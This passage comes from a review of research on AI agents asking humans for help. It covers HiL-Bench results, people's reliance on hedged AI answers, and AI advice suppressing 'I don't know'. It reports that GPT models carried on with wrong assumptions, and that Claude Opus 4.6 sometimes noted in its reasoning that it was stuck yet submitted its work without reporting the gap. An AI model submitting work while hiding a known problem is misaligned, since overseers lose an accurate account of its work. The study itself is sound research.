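*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies a similar threshold to an agent that can pass its task to a stronger model. The agent keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success. In simulations, the method failed when these estimates were badly calibrated. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions, in which the agent chooses whether to ask and the human chooses whether to check.

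### Agents that don't ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from early 2026 on tasks that the models could not complete without asking questions. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each. Of these gaps, 42% were missing necessary details, 36% were ambiguities and 22% were contradictions in the request. For instance, one database task was to count "quick pit stops", but "quick" was not defined. The models could question a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing detail if the question was about a real gap and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant.

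The table shows how often each model completed a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details supplied and then with gaps it had to ask about. "Gaps filled" is the share of gaps the model resolved by asking.

| Model | Database, full details | Database, must ask | Gaps filled | Programming, full details | Programming, must ask | Gaps filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
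| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

These results are low partly because an agent has to fill every gap in a task to complete it. An agent that fills 61% of gaps would fill all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time, if its chances of filling each one were independent. The models also asked many useless questions, with only 26% to 57% about a real gap, depending on the model and the type of task.

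The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, and they carried on with a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but did not always report it. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway, though it could have reported the omission in a sentence.

An agent can't solve this by asking all its questions at the start. When Claude could ask questions but could not look at the database or run anything, it filled only 11% of the gaps, because most of the gaps became apparent during the work.

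Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A final reward for the share of gaps filled further encouraged asking. After training, the model asked more relevant questions, filled more gaps and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague.

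This benchmark represents the easiest case for deference because the simulated colleague always answers correctly and is never busy. An agent that learned to ask under these conditions might ask too often in a company where managers are slow to reply and sometimes wrong.

### How people respond to stated doubt

An agent's report lowers the human's error rate only if the human interprets it correctly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people's reliance on an AI's answer depended heavily on its opening phrase. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's".

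However, people don't always respond in proportion to the doubt. The opening "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" also led only 4% to rely on the answer, although someone who is 95% sure could truthfully use it. "I'm fairly sure it's" led 68% to rely on the answer, well above the share for "I'm pretty sure it's", which means much the same. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and puts "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" before every answer. If people kept reacting as they did in the experiment, they would use only about three of the 80 right answers. More likely, they would learn to ignore the phrase, so it wouldn't warn them about the 20 wrong ones.

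In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people translated 14 expressions of uncertainty into probabilities. They generally gave higher numbers to more confident expressions, so words can convey which of two claims is more certain. Words are less reliable for conveying a particular number, especially across languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites linguistic research finding that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more phrases that strengthen a claim. A hedge that an English reader takes as a warning may sound like ordinary politeness in Japanese. An exact count, such as "I read 31 of the 40 files", avoids this problem.

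### Advice that makes people stop saying "I don't know"

A human who takes over a decision should also be able to recognise when nobody knows enough to make it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice can almost eliminate "I don't know" responses. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model, which the researchers had chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

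In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. This was the largest drop in the five experiments, but the others were similar. When no money was at stake, people declined 17% to 36% of questions without AI and 1% to 6% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Accuracy across the experiments without stakes fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as supplying answers to questions people would have declined.

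Three of the experiments also tested paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one. This made people somewhat more careful. In one of these experiments, the incentive raised the share of questions they declined from 32% to 41% without AI, and from 2% to 8% with it. Its payments work out to an average loss of about half a cent per question without AI and 6 cents with it. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it.

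Because the advice was wrong by design, these figures don't measure how much harm ordinary AI advice does. Following advice that is usually right is sensible, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people given such advice would abandon "I don't know" to the same extent. The questions were also about film trivia, so the results may not apply when the stakes are much higher, as with a contract worth millions.

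Still, the finding is a problem for deference, because an agent that hands over a decision usually sends a recommendation with it. If the human adopts the recommendation, the result is the same as with the manager who approves everything. In the worked example, asking would then be worth 1.8, one point less than if the agent had acted alone. A company could show reviewers the agent's list of gaps and have them form their own view before they see the recommendation.

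The experiments tested neither this nor advice that admits its limits. A simple test would be to add a true statement to the same wrong answers, for example that the model has read about the film but never seen it, and count how many people go back to saying they don't know.
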